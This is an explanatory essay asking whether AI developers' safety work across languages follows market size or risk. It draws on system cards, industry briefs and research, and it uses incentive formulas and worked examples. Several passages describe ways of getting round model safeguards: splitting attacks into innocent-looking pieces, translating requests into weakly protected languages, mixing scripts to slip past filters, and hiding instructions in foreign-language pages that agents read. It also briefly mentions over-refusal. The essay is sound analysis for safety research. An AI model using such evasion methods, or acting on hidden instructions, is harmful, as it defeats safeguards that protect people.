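# Does AI developers' safety work follow market size rather than risk across languages?

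## What safety effort in a language consists of and how it can be measured

AI safety work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, aims to keep them from doing harm, such as coaching someone through a suicide attempt or helping to build a weapon. People use these models in many languages, but developers do most of the safety work in English. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, safety training rarely takes place in other languages, and then only in a handful with plenty of digital text. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The commercial value of each language's users could explain the pattern, as could the developers' view of which dangers are gravest, or a shortage of data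 and qualified people.

Developers can report a model's knowledge in far more languages than its safety. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports the model's knowledge as an average over 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, but reports how safely it answers harmful requests as one pooled figure for seven.

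Part of that difference arises because safety tests cost more to run than knowledge tests. The knowledge test, Global MMLU, is a ready-made multiple-choice exam that a computer can mark by comparing letters. To mark an answer about self-harm, a person or program has to read it in the user's language and decide whether it would have helped someone do harm. The two counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the company ranks languages by revenue.

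### What developers have to divide between languages

Safety effort means the training data, testing, red-teaming, filters and staff time that a developer spends on preventing harm from its models. A model learns languages in pretraining, from an enormous amount of text. It learns what to refuse later, from a much smaller set of examples and human ratings. Mustafa and Wu (2026) point out in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that this later stage relies mainly on English data. A model can therefore write good Bengali even though most of its safety training was in English.

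Developers check the result with harmful-request tests. Anthropic's version covers 16 policy areas, and its main score is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives no harmful help. Anthropic also runs a matching set of requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, to detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Developers need both tests because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the first.

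Long conversations take more work to test. Anthropic has policy experts specify a pretend user's persona, aims and tactics. A second Claude model plays that user, and the grader applies a rubric for the specific kind of harm being tested. Translation alone isn't enough to adapt such a test to Hausa, because the persona, tactics and rubric all rely on assumptions about how people talk and what counts as harm where they live.

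In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. For example, an outside firm, 10a Labs, gave Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that native speakers do the red-teaming in each target language. For weapons, it asks for testers with both native fluency and expertise in the relevant chemistry or biology, a combination it describes as scarce.

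Outside the model itself, developers use filters to screen requests and answers, and place standing instructions ahead of every conversation. The instructions can make a large difference. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 94.67% without them and 99.53% with them, on Anthropic's own chatbot site. Because these figures are pooled across languages, they don't show whether the instructions help Hindi speakers as much as English speakers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it is also unclear whether the failures that researchers find outside English come from the model, the filters or both.

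Much of the cost is labour. Anthropic engages crowd workers through outside platforms to compare answers and attack the model, and its policy experts read the transcripts. To save on this labour, developers use model judges, which are language models that grade another model's answers. A judge needs a good grasp of the language. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, a paper from the research arm of the developer Cohere, expect judges to be less reliable where data are scarce. The evidence for this is mixed. The Frontier Model Forum describes joint testing in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and partner governments translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The judges differed most from human experts in Telugu and Japanese, even though Japanese text is plentiful.

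A high-resource language, such as Japanese, has a great deal of digital text and annotated data. A low-resource language has little of either, however many people speak it. Mustafa and Wu note that Bengali usually counts as low-resource despite having about 230 million native speakers. They distinguish the shortage of text from two others that directly affect safety, a lack of tests written for the language and a lack of institutions with the money and staff to write them. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in their review, 7 centred on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 benchmarks of general ability. They included those ten as reference points for method, so the fractions probably overstate the gap across the field. The nine do show that researchers can build tests in these languages when they have funding.

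Safety training done in one language can carry over to a model's behaviour in others, which is called cross-language transfer. If a model that learned in English to refuse requests for a bomb recipe also refuses them in Burmese, Burmese speakers get some protection even if the developer did no safety work in Burmese. How far transfer reaches is an empirical question, but because it occurs, a developer's effort in a language is a separate quantity from the protection its speakers get.

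### Market size and risk

Market size is the commercial value of a language's users to a developer. Revenue is the most direct measure, but developers record it by customer and country, not by language. A Danish firm may pay for a model and use it in English, so revenue from Denmark can overstate the market for Danish. Counts of paying users have the same problem, and they leave out free users who may pay later. The combined income of a language's speakers is the only one of these measures that outsiders can estimate for many languages. It reflects what people could spend, which may differ greatly from what the developer earns.

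Processing costs also differ between languages. Using data from 2023, Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT needed more tokens (the fragments into which a model breaks text) to encode the same content in less well-resourced scripts. A sentence in such a script therefore cost more to process, which reduces what a user on a flat subscription is worth to the developer.

Risk is the number of people exposed multiplied by how often the safeguards fail and how bad the result is. Suppose 2 million people use a model in one language and 20 million in another, and one user in a hundred makes a dangerous request each year. If safeguards fail 1% of the time in the first language and 3% in the second, the model gives 200 harmful answers a year in the first and 6,000 in the second. A threefold difference in failure rates is plausible. Mustafa and Wu cite tests by Yue Deng and colleagues (2024) in which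 models produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

Exposure depends on users, though, and not all speakers are users. A Hausa speaker with no phone runs no direct risk from a chatbot. Because income determines who gets online, it affects the measure of risk as well, and the current risk in widely spoken languages with mostly poor speakers is smaller than their populations suggest.

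Counting people equally is also a choice. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) estimates demand for language technology by weighting each language in proportion to n^τ, where n is its number of speakers and τ lies between 0 and 1. This counts every person equally when τ is 1 and every language equally when τ is 0. At τ = 1, the languages most worth improving included Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already served fairly well. Intermediate values raised the priority of Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. A measure of harm should set τ at or near 1, because harm falls on people. A developer guided strictly by risk might therefore still test Hindi long before Amharic, unless the safeguards in Amharic were much worse or the consequences of failure much graver.

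The severity term leaves out the most important distinction between kinds of harm. One kind is user harm, which affects the person using the model or those around them, such as harm from bad advice in a suicidal crisis. People in distress mostly write in their own language, so user harm in a language grows with the number of people who use the model in it.

Severe misuse is the use of a model to cause mass harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The user is the attacker and chooses the language, and the victims may live anywhere. If a model refuses a request in English but complies in a language with few speakers, a determined attacker can translate the request into that language and translate the answer back, even if hardly anyone else uses the model in that language. Unlike harm to users, which adds up across all languages, the risk of severe misuse therefore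 depends heavily on the language in which the model's safeguards are weakest. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum says adversarial testing should cover more languages than ordinary usage would suggest.

That does not justify testing weapons questions in all 7,000 languages. A leak in a language matters much only if the model can give useful technical help in it, and the Frontier Model Forum wants testers to measure uplift, meaning what the model adds to what the user could have done without it. The risk also depends on local conditions, since advice that would carry little risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help in a country with weak controls on access to biological materials. The brief's grounds for choosing languages include regional threat activity, speaker population and low-resource status.

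A developer trying to reduce harm to users would prioritize languages with many users and poor protection, while one trying to prevent severe misuse would prioritize languages that dangerous groups work in and those where safeguards fail most often. A developer concerned mainly about weapons could therefore leave its model's responses about suicide in Bengali untested, even if revenue played no part in the decision.

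### What it would mean for effort to track the market

If safety effort follows market size rather than risk, it should rise with commercial value among languages that carry similar risk, and extra risk should bring little or no extra effort among languages of similar commercial value. Showing only that commercially valuable languages get more effort is not enough, because a language can rank high on both measures. English is at or near the top in both commercial value and risk, so the attention it gets cannot show which of the two effort follows.

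Blasi and colleagues made this sort of comparison for research papers, predicting the number of publications on language technology that dealt with each language from either its number of users or the approximate GDP associated with those users. GDP gave a substantially smaller prediction error. They acknowledge that the two predictors are closely correlated, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters. The study also covers only academic papers from 2021 and earlier, which differ greatly from safety work inside companies, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about what drives that work.

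The most useful languages to examine are those whose priority depends on the yardstick used. Danish has few speakers, but they live in a rich country. Hausa and Bengali have many speakers, most of them on low incomes. Amharic and Burmese are spoken in countries in conflict, where people have little to spend and a model that helps write incitement can do exceptional damage. Danish should get more safety work than the other four if developers follow the market, and less if they follow harm to users, at least once enough speakers of the other four are online. A developer concerned mainly with severe misuse has no strong reason to favour either Danish or the other four, except where it sees a particular threat or weakness.

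Languages differ widely in their number of speakers. Bengali has 230 million, while *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) lists about 85 million for Nigerian Pidgin, 31 million for Igbo, 13 million for Chittagonian and 200,000 for Breton, in France. Income is much harder to measure by language because national accounts record it by country. Nigeria's income, for example, belongs to speakers of Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Pidgin and English, and many people speak more than one of these. Any income figure for a language therefore depends on how someone chooses to divide a country's GDP among its languages.

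Occhini and colleagues also counted the models available for each language on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Their fitted line implies that a language with ten times the speakers has about twice as many models. Breton has as many models as Igbo, which has about 150 times as many speakers. The count includes models of every kind and does not measure safety effort, but it shows that the number of speakers poorly predicts which languages people build technology for.

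Purchasing power does not explain all of the remainder. The languages with more models than their size predicts are overwhelmingly European, and they include Latin and Ancient Greek, which have no native speakers to sell to. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to academic prestige, cultural symbolism and copyright-free texts, and they credit European Union support for the relatively high number of models in Finnish and the Saami languages.

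Danish is an awkward test case because its speakers are rich and also have well-funded universities and archives. If Danish gets more safety effort than Hausa, both the market and the supply of data could explain the difference. Conflict can also limit the supply of data. Peppin and colleagues recount that 35 volunteers began collecting Burmese data for Aya, Cohere's multilingual project, and withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. A developer looking for Burmese safety data after that would have found less of it, however much it valued Burmese users. Comparisons between languages with roughly the same supply of data will therefore be stronger evidence than simple comparisons between languages with rich and poor speakers.

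The direct test would compare each developer's safety spending in each language with its revenue and the harm in that language. Neither Anthropic's card nor the Frontier Model Forum's brief breaks down spending by language. Peppin and colleagues found that developers do not routinely list the languages a model supports, and do not consistently disclose how much dedicated work each language received. The available evidence is therefore indirect. It consists of the languages a developer names in its test reports, the staff it assigns to them, and how often its models fail when outsiders test them. A listed language may have been tested with ten prompts or ten thousand. A reviewer who speaks Bengali may spend most of the week on English. A low failure rate in Danish could come from careful work in Danish or from English training that carried over.

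## The view that safety effort follows the market

Many critics of how developers divide their safety effort blame commercial incentives. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in an opinion piece for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, that market forces have not directed resources to the problems of low-resource languages, "and they are unlikely to do so". He says fierce competition between companies and between countries draws money into a few leading models built for a small set of dominant languages. African researchers made a similar complaint before ChatGPT existed. *AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021) concludes that they will have to build datasets themselves because their languages are of "low economic interest" to leading companies. According to the same paper, the top 100 languages in the field cover 96% of the world's GDP but less than 60% of its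 people.

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to safety in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*. They write that unless companies treat safety across languages as a core requirement, "teams will rationally underinvest in the long tail", meaning the thousands of languages with little data and little commercial demand. Even when a company improves a model's abilities in a language, the safety work tends to come later and to rely on translated data, fewer raters and less red-teaming. Underinvestment can be rational even for staff who care a great deal about Hausa speakers, if their budget is set by other priorities.

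Peppin and colleagues hold a milder version of this view. They name "fewer economic incentives" as one reason some languages get less study, alongside weak institutional support, political oppression, the burdens of taking part and the lack of routes into research. They don't rank these causes, so their paper supports the claim that money matters, but not that it matters most.

### What a developer gains by covering a language

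The cost of covering a language depends little on how many people use it. The developer needs native speakers to write and review prompts, a test set, and checks that the model judge grades answers as a person would. A good set of harmful requests in Danish costs about the same to write whether one million people use the model in Danish or five million. The return, by contrast, grows with the business at stake. A developer interested only in profit would cover a language if

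n × v × s + L + P > F

where n is the number of users in the language, v is the yearly profit from each, and s is the share of that profit that better safety would win or keep. L is the expected saving in fines and lawsuits, P is the expected saving in damage from bad press, and F is the yearly cost of covering the language.

For society as a whole, covering the language is worthwhile if

n × h × d > F

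where h is the number of serious harms prevented per user each year and d is the cost of each harm to whoever suffers it. Profit per user does not appear in this second condition.

A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that better safety saves 1% of the profit from a language and prevents one serious harm a year for every 20,000 users. Suppose also that each harm costs its victims $20,000, and that L and P are zero.

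| | Language of a rich country | Language of a poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 million | 10 million |
| Yearly profit per user | $40 | $1 |
| Profit that better safety keeps | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly cost of covering the language | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Serious harms prevented each year | 100 | 500 |
| Value of the harm prevented | $2 million | $10 million |

The developer covers the rich country's language and makes a net gain of $300,000. It leaves the other language uncovered, although the same spending there would prevent five times as many harms. The languages most likely to be neglected in this way have many users, who have low incomes and get little legal or press attention. This probably describes Hausa, Amharic and Burmese, and perhaps Bengali. Breton has so few speakers that it might well fail both conditions.

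A large developer could easily afford $500,000. But it might earn more by putting the same staff and money into English, so a language may have to return well over F before anyone works on it.

The result also depends on how the developer makes money. In the example, raising the yearly profit per user in the poor country from $1 to just over $5 would make coverage profitable. Advertising can raise profit per user where few people will buy a subscription. IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026) reports that OpenAI is extending advertising to Indian users of its free and low-priced plans. If the market view is right, this should make safety work in Indian languages a better investment, even though the danger to Indian users has not changed.

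### Why harm to other people drops out of the sum

The developer's condition does not include the harm itself, h × d. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction. Suppose a model helps someone write incitement in Amharic and a mob then attacks a family. The family may never have used the model and has no subscription to cancel, so their loss affects the developer only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a news story. A family in Ethiopia would find it hard to sue a company in California, and a story in Amharic may never reach the company's main customers. L and P are therefore likely to be small in many places where v is small.

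Harm to customers only partly affects the developer. When a user is harmed after bad advice, the developer may lose that person's subscription, worth far less than what the user lost. Safety is also hard for users to judge. They notice clumsy grammar immediately, but most never see how a model answers a dangerous request, and a Hausa speaker can't easily tell that an English speaker would have received a safer answer. This makes s small and gives developers a stronger reason to improve fluency than safety, which fits the delay that Lucas and colleagues describe.

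Market size matters less for severe misuse. If an attacker got help with a biological weapon by writing in Burmese, the scandal would reach the developer's customers everywhere, even if few of them spoke Burmese. Even a developer that cared only about profit would therefore have a reason to fix weak safeguards in Burmese. The market view mainly explains how developers treat harm to users and local harms such as incitement.

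### How poor service can keep a language unprofitable

Both sides of the developer's condition also depend on its earlier work. Peppin and colleagues describe a "vicious cycle" that begins with synthetic data, which is text that one model writes and developers use to train another. This text is good enough only in languages that models already handle well, so those languages gain most from the technique. In low-resource languages, unreliable model judges then make it harder to tell whether a change has helped, and higher token counts make the model more expensive to use.

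The cycle Peppin and colleagues describe explains why data and quality stay poor, but it does not include a fall in usage, which the market view needs if poor service is to shrink the market. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for that step in a Microsoft study, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*. Across 147 countries and economies, they found that 9.9% of working-age people used AI where the main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Most of this gap reflects other differences between the countries. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, they estimated a shortfall of 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of usage in the low-resource-language countries.

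That estimate is in the direction the loop requires, but it is imprecise. The 95% interval for the shortfall runs from 4% to 38% of current usage, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just include zero. The estimate also assigns each country a single main language, which is a crude measure for places where most people speak several.

Some people respond to poor service by switching languages. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied conversations with a free chatbot and found that English was overrepresented in places whose main languages the models served badly. When a Hausa speaker gives up and writes in English, the developer gains no Hausa conversation and records one more user of English. Safety work can contribute to this switching. Lucas and colleagues argue that over-refusal pushes people to change languages,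 which further reduces the data in their own. However, switching lowers the immediate risk, because a person who writes in English gets the protection of English safety training.

Over time, poor service can reduce n while scarce data raise F. Academic research does not reliably fill the gap, because researchers face a similar incentive problem. Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages were not cited more often. Peppin and colleagues therefore want outside funding for datasets and research.

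Schlaepfer also predicts that the gap will widen over time. Misra and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the usage gap between 2024 and 2025. One year is too short to settle the question, and a loop of this kind could also hold the gap steady.

### OpenAI's choice of India

In November 2025, OpenAI released IndQA, a test of Indian languages and culture. In *Introducing IndQA* (2025), OpenAI called India "an obvious starting point" because about a billion people there do not use English as their primary language, the country has 22 official languages (at least seven with over 50 million speakers), and it was ChatGPT's second-largest market. In *OpenAI launches IndQA to test AI on Indian languages*, Hussain (2025) quotes an OpenAI executive who put "market size" first, ahead of linguistic diversity and cultural richness.

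IndQA measures capability, not safety. Its 2,278 questions cover subjects such as architecture, food, literature, law and sport in ten Indian languages, English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Experts wrote the questions and a grading rubric for each, and a model judge checks the answers against the rubric. The score doesn't show whether a model would refuse to help with a crime in Tamil or respond well to a suicidal user in Odia. But OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts on the project, all native-level speakers of the relevant language, which shows that it could find qualified people once it decided to pay for them. Safety testing needs the same kind of recruitment, but of people with different expertise.

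Whether India counts as a large market depends on the measure. Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that India accounted for 16% of downloads but less than 1% of in-app revenue worldwide. The average Indian download therefore earned less than a sixteenth of the world average. OpenAI was also giving up revenue there at the time, because it had made its ChatGPT Go plan free for Indian users, as Business Standard reported. A year later India had become ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), but the company's head in India said it was still difficult to turn those users into paying subscribers.

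India was therefore an odd place to start, judging by current revenue. The choice makes commercial sense if OpenAI expected to earn money from its Indian users later, and the arrival of advertising suggests that it did. But a company that simply wanted to serve the most people would also have chosen India. The announcement shows that market size was among OpenAI's reasons, but not how much it mattered.

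### Predictions that could fail

The Indian case also shows that the market view could easily become impossible to refute. If a supporter can count current revenue in Denmark, future revenue in India and the number of users somewhere else, almost any choice of language will look commercially motivated, so a fair test has to set the measure of market size in advance.

Bengali and Danish are a good pair for checking the market view. Bengali usually counts as low-resource, but Misra and colleagues put it in the same class as Danish for the amount of text available. The view predicts that developers will test Danish at least as thoroughly as Bengali, even after allowing for differences in the supply of text. If developers consistently put more safety effort into Bengali while it earns them less, the view is wrong about that pair.

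Changes over time within a language would be stronger evidence, because they hold the language constant. If the view is right, safety effort in Hindi and Tamil should grow after advertising begins to earn money in India, and grow faster than in comparable languages whose markets haven't changed. New evidence of harm in a language whose speakers are poor should have little effect unless it brings lawsuits or bad publicity. Staffing should show the same bias, as Facebook's misinformation budget did when most of it went to the United States. A new law with large fines should also increase effort, but that would support only the broader claim that developers respond to private returns, because the fines would raise L without changing the size of the market.

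A similar prediction about capability has already had mixed results. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. They compared the scores with each language's economic footprint:

LEF(ℓ) = Σ GDP(c) × speakers(ℓ, c) / population(c)

The formula multiplies the GDP of each country where a language has official status by the share of the population that speaks it, and adds up the results. This is one way to divide national income between languages, but it treats every speaker in a country as having the average income, counts bilingual people more than once, and gives a language without official status a footprint of zero.

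Among the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, scores tended to rise with a language's economic footprint, although the correlation was statistically significant for only two. The two commercial models showed no such pattern, with correlations of −0.13 and −0.02. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese, which has one of the smallest footprints in the set, and 91.8 in English. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.6 in Maltese and 84.4 in English, but still beat every open-weight model in Maltese. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023), an earlier study of dialects, found that GDP had a small effect that varied between models, and no effect on machine translation.

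These results count against the idea that leading commercial models perform well only in profitable languages. They are weaker evidence about safety effort, because a model may do well in Maltese thanks to abilities that carry over from other languages at almost no extra cost to the developer, and because users notice ability more readily than safety. The games also covered few languages outside Europe and none from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, where neglect should be worst if the market view is right. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that equal treatment for Europe's smaller languages depends on "effort that market incentives do not reward".

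### Whether a risk-minded developer would do the same

Defenders of the developers can reply that anyone trying to prevent harm would also start with the largest groups of users. This is partly right, because the number of users, n, and the fixed cost, F, appear in both conditions above. Early work on widely used languages and neglect of very small ones are therefore no evidence for the market view.

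The two approaches differ where profit per user differs. According to Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs*, India accounted for 13.7% of ChatGPT mobile app installs by 2025 and the United States for 10.3%, but Americans generated over 38% of the app's revenue. A developer that divided its safety effort by users would give India about a third more than the United States, before considering whether safeguards fail more often in Indian languages. A developer that divided it by revenue would give the United States many times more than India. Many Indians use ChatGPT in English, so these figures do not directly show the shares for Hindi or Tamil.

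A developer that prioritizes risk might also start with the languages of rich countries, because experts and data are easier to find there and it can work out its methods before using them elsewhere. At first, its choices would look the same as those of a developer following revenue. Their choices would diverge later, once the methods worked and the next languages in line were ones like Bengali and Hausa, which have many users but bring in little revenue.

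## The view that developers put the gravest risks first, whatever the language

A developer accused of following revenue can reply that it puts the gravest dangers first, and that those dangers have little to do with who its customers are. A biological weapon could kill people in many countries, whatever language its maker typed in. A developer that spends most of its safety budget on preventing such attacks has no obvious reason to divide that money by language, and it may test in English because dangerous abilities are easiest to measure there. The reply also depends on safety training in English carrying over to other languages. If it does, spending little on Bengali does little harm.

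### How the frameworks direct effort

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and the two work in much the same way. Each company picks a few dangers and sets thresholds for the capabilities that would make a catastrophe more likely. It tests new models against these thresholds and adds safeguards when a model reaches one, or when the company can't rule that out.

Both companies applied their thresholds to models they released in September 2026. Anthropic measured dangerous abilities mainly on Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most capable public model at the time.

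| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Company's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and chemical | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Treated as past the lower, short of the upper |
| Anthropic, cyber | Meaningful help with known methods of attack | Runs whole operations alone and develops new methods | Past the lower, approaching the upper |
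| OpenAI, biological and chemical | Meaningful help for novices to create known severe threats | Helps experts create highly dangerous new threats, or does all the engineering alone | Treated as past the lower, short of the upper |
| OpenAI, cyber | Removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | Past the upper |

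Developers' judgements of risk affect how much safety work each model gets. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had the top level of cyber ability. It then put more work into training Astra to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to extract help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The set exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built it from prompts aimed at its earlier models.

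Less capable models get less testing. OpenAI skipped the upper-threshold biological tests for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every lower-threshold test. Anthropic may leave out uplift trials when a model does not advance the frontier. It also gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those on some older models, because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Within a single risk category, OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because a biological attack could do more harm.

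None of these decisions depends on what a language's speakers spend, and some probably lose the company business. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cyber filters still block some harmless work because the company chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model. But a developer interested only in profit would also fear the scandal of a major attack, so heavy spending on severe misuse fits both the severity view and the market view.

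### The scale of the tests and the languages used

Outside firms do part of this work. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, trying to get it to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. According to Anthropic, the firm never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it succeeded in four sessions by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 questions, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses. The attacker extracted useful information on two questions, both of the kind with good and bad uses.

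Anthropic had biology and chemistry experts plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and score how much it added, from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading specialist). The biology experts' median score was 2. In a separate exercise to test whether generalists with a model could match specialists, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the generalists' and specialists' plans apart.

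OpenAI used SecureBio, a non-profit, for biology and the security firm Irregular for cyber. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Four more firms tried to break the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming took 200,000 hours of processor time, counting only the time used by the model under attack.

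Neither company says what languages these testers used. Anthropic names no human language in its cyber section or in its account of the expert red-teaming and virology tests, and OpenAI names none in its account of biological, chemical and cyber testing. Anthropic does name seven languages for its tests of ordinary harmful requests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian.

That silence does not prove that the testers used only English, because an automated attacker is a language model and may switch languages if that works. Better evidence comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, which in July 2026 described evaluations and public benchmarks for these dangers as "especially concentrated in English". The Forum had little to gain by exaggerating a weakness in its members' work.

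### Why English may be enough for measuring ability

Some of these tests measure what a model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic generally gave its biology and chemistry experts an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. The developer wants the highest score it can get on these tests, and English is usually among a model's best languages, so repeating them in Hausa would mostly produce lower scores. Many of the tasks also barely involve human language, because the model has to write code that breaks into a browser, or predict how a change to a virus's shell will affect it.

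Comparing models with people also gives developers a reason to keep the tests in English. For one test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic's partner had results from 57 people in the American job market for machine learning in biology. OpenAI compares its models' scores on one virology test with those of 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. If a developer translated a written test, it could no longer be sure the comparison was fair, because a translated question may be easier or harder than the original.

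Secrecy is another reason, because the questions can contain details that would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every translator, translation service or annotation platform creates another chance of a leak. American export controls may also restrict who can see the material. These constraints are unrelated to revenue, and they apply much less to a test about suicide or hate speech.

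The Forum nonetheless thinks that testing only in English may understate what a model can do, because some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages. It gives no measured example, and a model may be able to use in English what it learned from Russian text. Its point about uplift is more persuasive. Without a model, someone who reads only Burmese can find much less online than someone who reads English, so the same answer could help the Burmese reader more. The Forum wants testers to build a separate baseline for each language, using web searches in that language.

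### The claim that English safety training carries over

If English safety training carried over completely to other languages, concentrating on English, where experts and data are plentiful, would be the most efficient way to protect Hausa speakers. But even if most of it carries over, speakers of other languages could still get several times as many harmful answers as English speakers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of dangerous requests in every language before safety training, and English training cuts this to 1% in English. If 90% of the improvement carries over to Bengali, the Bengali rate falls by 17.1 points to 2.9%, almost three times the English rate. If half carries over, it falls only to 10.5%.

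The claim is also more plausible for some harms than for others. Instructions for making a nerve agent involve the same chemistry and are dangerous in any language. But incitement in Amharic may depend on a local insult or a reference to an old massacre that has no English equivalent, so training in English may never have covered anything like it.

Researchers can test this claim by giving a model the same harmful requests in many languages, with and without its filters. If the claim is right, the model should refuse at similar rates across languages, including those that had no safety training of their own, and more English training should reduce failures everywhere. The Forum says evidence is emerging that safety is weaker outside English, so developers can't assume the claim holds.

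### Attackers can choose their language

The case for English is much weaker when the question is whether the safeguards hold, because an attacker can try several languages. OpenAI already scores some of its tests in this spirit. It gives an attacker a number of attempts and counts the model as safe only if it resists all of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

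1 − (1 − p)^n

Applied to the invented failure rates above, with 20 attempts, the formula gives:

| Share of the English improvement that carries over | Harmful answers per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 18% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 44% |
| Half | 10.5% | 89% |

These chances are probably too high, because real attempts are not independent, and a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. But they show why good results in English are weak evidence of how well a model will resist an attacker in a weaker language.

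Translation is the simplest method, but the Frontier Model Forum also describes attackers who mix languages in one prompt, or write a language in a different script so that filters miss it. Others hide instructions in foreign-language text on a web page or in a document that an AI agent will read. The victim could then be a paying English-speaking customer whose agent opens a page in Burmese.

A language in which the safeguards generally failed would be a serious weakness by Anthropic's own criteria. The company rates a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) by how much ability it gives the attacker, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Writing in such a language would work on many tasks, take little effort with translation software, and occur to almost anyone. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity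 jailbreak in Fable 5.1, but this is less reassuring without knowing which languages the testers tried.

OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer in biology because it expects an attacker to need repeated help as problems come up. Weak safeguards in one language could also undermine this reason for confidence, since an attacker who found that language could keep using it at every step, at least until OpenAI's monitoring detected the account. OpenAI's scenarios for biological and chemical attacks include state programmes and non-state groups, and many of the people involved will not have English as their first language.

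One of developers' two good answers is that a safety failure matters little in a language where the model gives poor technical help. That is less reassuring now that GPT-5.4 has done about as well in Maltese as in English in Hakimov and colleagues' dialogue games.

Some filters may also depend little on the language of the request. The first stage of Anthropic's cyber filter reads the model's internal activity, and a second model then examines anything suspicious. OpenAI uses similar classifiers. If a model represents a plan to break into a server in much the same way in Burmese and in English, such a filter could catch both. It is reasonable to hope so, but this hasn't been demonstrated, because neither company reports how well these filters work in each language.

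A developer that put the gravest risks first would have a strong reason to test for them in other languages. Repeating Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of testing in each of 20 languages would take 1,480 hours, less than one person's working year. That is little labour for a company that can use 200,000 hours of processor time on red-teaming, although finding skilled attackers who are fluent in each language would be harder than paying them. The developer could also start with a few languages, and the Forum proposes tiers of coverage for this purpose.

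The pattern across harms also fits poorly with the severity view. Anthropic names seven languages for its tests of ordinary harmful requests and none for its cyber tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many existing multilingual safety projects concentrate on issues such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety, with little coverage of weapons or advanced cyberattacks. If severity decided which languages to test, the gravest dangers would be tested in the most languages. Secrecy and the shortage of experts may explain why they aren't, but then those constraints, rather than severity, are determining the coverage.

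### What severity leaves undecided

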